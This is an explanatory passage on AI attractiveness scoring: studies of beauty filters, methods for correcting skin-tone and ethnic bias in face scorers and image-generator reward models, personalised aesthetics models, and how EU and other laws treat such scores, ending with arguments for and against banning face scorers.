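Beauty filters, which show users an improved version of their own face rather than a number to aim for, have been studied more than scoring apps. *Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which surgeons and other researchers photographed ten women with and without the filter and used software to map nearly a thousand points on each face. The filter made the upper lip 25% taller on average and the lower lip 16% taller, narrowed the tip and base of the nose, and widened the jaw. Many other changes to the shape of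 the face were under 10%, which helps the result look real. The skin changed most, losing wrinkles, dark patches and the hollows under the eyes.

Much of this matches what cosmetic clinics sell, so a user sees what treatment might do but may also expect more than surgery can deliver. The study measured how the filter changed pictures of ten women, not how anyone felt. However, The Conversation's *Perfect bodies and perfect lives* reports that editing apps and AI filters significantly affect young people's body image and wellbeing. That makes harm from scoring apps more likely, though they might affect people differently, since a score can be insulting while a filter is flattering.

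No direct research yet shows that AI beauty ratings cause people to starve themselves or exercise to excess, according to The Korea Times's account of Branley-Bell's argument. Branley-Bell also thinks abusive partners could use the scores to control people, but there is no direct evidence of this either. Comparing app users with everyone else would not show whether the ratings cause starvation or excessive exercise, because people who already dislike their faces are more likely to download a scoring app. A better study would recruit adults who were about to try one and randomly give half of them the usual report and half the same advice without a number. It would then measure how both groups felt about their faces that day and a month later.

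## Repairing, replacing or restricting the scores

Researchers have not yet shown how much harm scoring apps do, but the faults in the scores are clearer. Developers can try to correct a scorer's bias, or replace its single score with a result that reflects how people disagree. Legislators and companies can also limit what the scores are used for.

### Correcting a scorer for bias

One repair is to have more varied people rate more varied faces. Each of the 60 raters behind SCUT-FBP5500 scored more than 5,000 faces, and Wei and colleagues point out that this limits the range of views and probably tires the raters. They know of only one set of rated faces, AHEAD, that varies in age, sex and ethnicity together. But when Hamel and Busch trained a scorer on MEBeauty, which has more varied raters and faces, it was hardly fairer than their other scorer. Averaging the ratings of a more varied panel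 also still hides the disagreements between its members.

Developers can also correct the scores after training. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*. The team, which included a researcher at the cosmetics company L'Oréal, trained a network on 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA to predict the "Attractive" label. On average, the labellers were less likely to call a woman attractive the darker her skin was. The network exaggerated this gap for women with the darkest skin.

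The researchers measured skin tone as an angle:

angle = arctan( (L − 50) / b ) × 180° / π

L is the skin's lightness from 0 to 100, and b is how yellow, as opposed to blue, its colour is. Lighter skin has a larger angle. Dermatologists often divide this scale into six fixed groups, named after Thomas Fitzpatrick, but those boundaries need not fall where the unequal treatment begins. A program called FairGroups tries different boundaries and keeps the ones that make this sum largest:

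Σ pₖ (rₖ − r)²

Here pₖ is the share of photographs in group k, rₖ is the share of that group the network classifies as attractive, and r is the share of all photographs it classifies as attractive. The sum is high when the network classifies large groups as attractive at very different rates.

The correction then replaces each woman's score based on her rank within her skin-tone group. For example, a woman who scores higher than 70% of her group receives the score at the 70% mark of a distribution shared by all groups. The table gives the results. Its last column measures the dependence between scores and skin tone, from 0 when they are independent to a maximum of 1.

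| Correction | Agreement with the labels | Link between score and skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Six Fitzpatrick groups | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

FairGroups cut the link between skin tone and score by about 70% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy here means agreement with labellers who favoured lighter skin, so part of that drop is intended. The method also requires each woman's skin tone when scoring her, so a service that wants fairer scores has to collect more sensitive data.

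Equalising the groups' average scores still leaves a single standard of beauty in place, because the correction never changes anyone's rank within her own group. Park and He found that models trained on this label count signs of larger body size against women. If the network ranks a heavier dark-skinned woman below a slimmer one, the correction keeps that order. More dark-skinned women will pass any cut-off, but they will be the ones who already came closest to what CelebA's labellers liked.

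Another approach is to remove ethnicity from the features a scorer uses. Boukhari (2025), in *FairViT-GAN*, trained a second network to guess from those features whether a face was Asian or white, and trained the scorer to make that guess fail. The gap between the two groups' average errors reportedly fell from 0.035 to 0.006 points on a five-point scale. But the reported error for all faces, 0.2094, is lower than the error for either group (0.211 and 0.217), which is arithmetically impossible. Boukhari also takes the second network's final accuracy of 52.1% as proof that it was only guessing. About 73% of SCUT-FBP5500's faces are Asian, however, so a program that always answered "Asian" would do far better than 52.1% unless the test set was balanced. Even if the results hold, a small error gap means only that the scorer matches its panel's ratings equally well for both groups.

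The reward models that train image generators may be easier to correct, because they are supposed to judge the picture and not the person in it. Mannering and colleagues adjusted their scores with a simple formula:

corrected score = original score + β₀ × predicted attractiveness of the face + β₁

They chose the two β values to make the corrected score as independent of attractiveness as possible while changing it as little as possible. On 9,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, no corrected score had a correlation above 0.11. The correction depends on a network trained on CelebA's labels, so it removes only what those labellers meant by attractive. It also has to be switched off when a user asks for an attractive face. Preventing the bias when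 collecting votes would be better, and Mannering and colleagues suggest studying how ImageReward did this. Its raters described each picture and graded its quality before ranking them, which may have kept their attention on the picture.

Taylor and colleagues warn that people can be harmed by being included in a generator's training data as well as by being left out, because a generator trained on more pictures of a group can make more convincing fakes of its members. Women are already over-represented among the LAION predictor's highest-rated pictures, and they are the main targets of apps that make fake nude images. Independent artists and photographers are also well represented, and some have lost work to generators. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows which commercial models used the predictor, so they cannot trace a particular harm to it. Even so,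 developers should ask what a system will do with people's pictures before collecting more of them.

### Giving up the single score

Taylor and colleagues think any single number for beauty will be deeply flawed, so they would have developers measure properties that a picture plainly has, such as photorealism, and say which ones a generator favours. An artist could then choose a generator that suits her work. AVA's creators did something similar in 2012 when they grouped photographs into 14 styles, including motion blur and long exposure. Taylor and colleagues expect companies to resist the proposal, since a company that admits its model is better for some purposes than others can't easily advertise it as the best.

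A service that needs to report opinions could show how they are distributed, since models such as NIMA can predict the full spread of ratings. "Three people in ten would love this photograph" is more useful to a gallery than an average score of 5. The benefit is less clear for faces, because a teenager who learns what share of strangers would give her the lowest mark may be better informed but also more upset.

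Separate scores for separate communities would keep some of the differences that averaging removes. Maître describes two early attempts with photographs. One dataset recorded which expert gave each rating, so users could follow the expert they most agreed with. Another project used captions, colours and textures to look for communities of taste among members of the photo-sharing site Flickr. It found groups such as "architecture" and "black and white", whose members may have shared an interest in a subject more than a taste. Maître was not entirely convinced by the results.

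Defining communities by ethnicity or nationality would be simpler but worse. About half of people's stable taste in faces is particular to the individual, so a "Korean score" or a "Black score" would be wrong for many Korean and Black viewers. It would also encourage people to treat an average taste as an inherent trait of the group.

### Learning one person's taste

A personalised model predicts what one viewer will like, so researchers need data that records who gave each rating. According to *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, FLICKR-AES (2017) was among the earliest such datasets, followed by PARA in 2022 and LAPIS, which covers artworks, in 2025. *On the Role of Individual Differences* (2025) reports that PARA has 31,220 photographs, each rated by about 25 of its 438 raters, and records the raters' age, education, personality and experience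 of art.

Training a model on one person's ratings alone works badly, because people will rate only a few pictures before they get bored. Modern methods therefore begin with everyone else. The best recent example that needs only a few ratings is Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*. Their method has four steps:

1. Six open multimodal models look at each picture. The method records the probability each gives to every score from 1 to 10, along with its internal activity, and condenses these and other image data into 390 numbers.
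2. For each of many earlier raters, it finds the weights that best turn those numbers into that person's ratings. The average of all the weights is a model of the crowd.
3. It calculates how the earlier raters' weights differ from the average. Some may like dark pictures more than the crowd does, for example, and others portraits.
4. When a new person rates a few pictures, the method moves that person's weights away from the average, mainly in directions in which other people are known to differ.

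A version with a single preference shows how far the last step goes. Let d be the average amount by which someone's ratings of dark pictures exceed the crowd's predicted ratings, n the number of dark pictures rated, T the variance between people in this preference, and N the variance of the noise in one rating. The offset to add to the crowd's score is

offset = d × nT / (nT + N)

Suppose that T is 0.25, N is 0.5 and the person rates dark pictures 0.6 points above the crowd. After one picture, the model adds only 0.2 points, because one high rating could be an accident. After ten pictures, it adds 0.5 points.

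Jadhav and colleagues tested the method on pictures that each person had rated but the model had not seen. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The middle column covers the 50 PARA raters who agreed least with everyone else.

| What the model learned from | PARA photographs | Raters least like the crowd | LAPIS artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of the person's ratings, nothing else | 0.325 | 0.246 | 0.265 |
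| Other people only | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| Other people and 10 of the person's ratings | 0.648 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| Other people and 100 of the person's ratings | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.627 |

For ordinary photographs, nearly all of the predictive performance comes from the crowd's ratings, and 100 personal ratings add only 0.036. For art, they add 0.206, which fits the evidence that people agree least about art. Networks trained from start to finish on PARA do better on a different version of the photograph test, reaching up to 0.739 with 100 ratings. Personal details help much less than personal ratings. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) lists a model that reached 0.695 on PARA without personal details and 0.705 with the raters' personality traits.

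These results are for photographs and art. There is less evidence for faces, but it suggests that a similar method could work. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) compared how SCUT-FBP5500's raters departed from the panel's average. Pairs of raters who departed in similar ways on Asian faces tended to do so on white faces too, with a correlation of 0.67, so a personal offset learned from one group of faces might carry over to another. But when seven of the raters scored every face again, their individual departures correlated at only 0.12 with the earlier ones. A single rating is a very poor measure of a person's own taste, so a model would need many.

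Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, had a chatbot interview 30 people about their taste and asked them to rate 300 photographs on a five-point scale. The participants were in their twenties, and 25 were men. The system's average error was 0.549 points, against 0.561 for a network that used each person's ratings without the interview. The system also came closer to people's ratings than their own second ratings did, or than other participants who had studied the same material. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person can later.

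Noise in the ratings explains much of why a model can predict a person's rating more accurately than their own second rating does. Each rating combines the person's taste with some noise. A model that predicted the taste perfectly would miss only the noise in the first rating. A second rating has noise of its own, so it would differ from the first by about 1.4 times as much (√2), even if the person's taste had not changed. Beating the second rating therefore doesn't show that a model captures someone's taste better than they do.

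Personalised models also treat taste as fixed. Hume expected a reader to prefer Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty, but a model that profiled the reader at twenty would keep offering Ovid. This matters most for teenagers, whose taste is still forming. Evidence from twins suggests that private taste in faces comes largely from individual experience, so a feed that shows a fourteen-year-old only the kind of face that held her attention last month may help to form the taste it is meant to predict. Nobody has measured this effect, which would require following people for years.

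Personalisation also does little for people with unusual tastes. Jadhav and colleagues state that their method pulls predictions towards the majority, so it works least well for people unlike any earlier rater. The benefit to the people being judged is uncertain. Someone most dating-app users would pass over might reach the few who would like them. But personalisation can also replace the prejudice in a single shared score with each user's own, since an accurate model of a user who consistently rejects Black people will learn to stop showing that user Black people.

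### What the EU's AI Act covers

No major law mentions beauty scores by name, so the rules depend on how someone uses them. The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13 2024*) bans some uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk. Article 5 bans biometric categorisation, which sorts people by data about their bodies, including their faces, when it is used to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Attractiveness is not on that list, so the ban does not cover an ordinary face scorer. A contest like Beauty.AI, which compared entrants with models of their own racial group, could break the ban if its software inferred each person's race from the photograph.

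The AI Act's next tier down, for high-risk systems, has the same gap. The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) covers biometric categorisation "according to sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". A recital, one of the Act's explanatory notes, links these to the sensitive data in data protection law, which include ethnic origin and health but not attractiveness. The Act also exempts categorisation that is a necessary part of another service, and another recital gives filters on social networks as a possible example. If TikTok's attractiveness model only adjusts a filter, it is probably exempt. If it ranks people, the exemption is harder to claim, but the company could still argue that attractiveness is not a protected characteristic.

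Annex III also covers AI for recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. A video-interview program that scored applicants' looks would count as high-risk, whatever its makers called the score. Its provider would have to examine the training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Employers would have to tell applicants they were using it. An employer who adapts a general chatbot to evaluate applicants can take on the provider's duties too.

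These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will require an employer's scorer to be well documented and supervised, but it will not forbid scoring looks.

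### Feeds, faces and discrimination

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. TikTok would have to disclose that it ranked videos by attractiveness only if this were among the most significant criteria. Very large platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, but such a feed could still favour faces that hold most people's attention. These platforms must assess and reduce serious risks to users, including discrimination and harm to minors or to mental health. Ranking by looks could plausibly pose either risk.

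The most useful provision may be Article 40, which lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study such risks. This gives them a legal way to find out whether attractiveness scores affect reach, which they cannot determine by examining the app. The European Commission is pursuing TikTok under the same Act, but its preliminary findings of 6 February 2026 concern addictive design, not beauty scoring.

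The American state lawsuits won't settle the question soon either. Minnesota joined the states suing TikTok in 2025, and Kentucky's case is going ahead, but Kentucky does not challenge ranking by looks.

Data protection law applies more directly to the scoring apps. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a score attached to that person. The company running an app therefore needs a legal basis for producing a score, and must give users a copy if they ask. If the company relies on consent, children below an age limit that each country sets between 13 and 16 need a parent's permission. The stricter rules for biometric data apply only when a company uses the data to identify someone, which scoring a face does not require.

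The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. An attractiveness score that determined who got a job interview would be a close parallel.

Illinois has one of the strictest laws in the United States, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue over violations. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not cover face data that could not identify anyone. The law may therefore not cover apps that measure a face and then discard the measurements.

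A few places ban discrimination by appearance itself:

| Place | Law | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| France | Labour Code and Penal Code | "Physical appearance" |
| Washington DC | Human Rights Act | "Personal appearance", including bodily characteristics, dress and grooming |
| Victoria, Australia | Equal Opportunity Act 2010 | "Physical features", including height, weight and size |

These laws apply to decisions such as hiring, whether a person or a machine makes them. A French employer who rejects an applicant because of a low face score is in the same legal position as one who rejects the applicant for being ugly. The laws allow exceptions, such as Victoria's for acting and modelling jobs. The laws' main weakness is that discrimination is hard to prove, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. It is also unclear how far the laws reach beyond jobs, housing and services.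 A platform that shows someone's videos to few people because of a low score has not clearly refused them a service. Most other places have no such law, but an employer there may still break sex or race discrimination law if a scorer disadvantages women or an ethnic group.

### Whether to build face scorers at all

The first argument against building scores of people's looks is that they do little good. Someone choosing a profile photograph needs only to compare their own pictures, and someone with acne needs advice about skin. Ranking strangers or telling a teenager she is a 4 mainly serves the company doing the scoring. A more accurate score would only reproduce the raters' prejudices more closely. People also use scores for purposes they weren't built for. Schuhmann built the LAION predictor to choose training pictures, and other people used it to measure artistic quality. A company that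 has a face scorer for its filters can use it in its feed without telling anyone.

The strongest objection to a ban is that it would be hard to define and easy to avoid. General chatbots can rate a face because they learned from captions, without anyone building that ability separately. A recommender system that learns from viewing time can favour attractive people without scoring anyone's looks. Removing the software would not end the prejudice either, since TikTok's moderators judged who was ugly by eye.

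A complete ban would also remove tools that expose the problem. Alvero and colleagues used face scorers to show that generators widened the gap between white and Black faces, and Mannering and colleagues' correction needs a face scorer to work. Adults may also reasonably want a blunt opinion of their own photograph.

These objections count against banning the software more than against banning particular uses of it. The EU's AI Act already restricts another kind of face reading by use. It forbids software that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and allows it elsewhere. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their explicit consent or that make child sexual abuse material, but doesn't ban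 image generators altogether. Legislators could similarly forbid scoring people's looks to decide whom to hire or how widely to show their posts, and forbid selling such scores to children. Researchers could still study the scorers, and companies would have to show that theirs weren't being used for the forbidden purposes.
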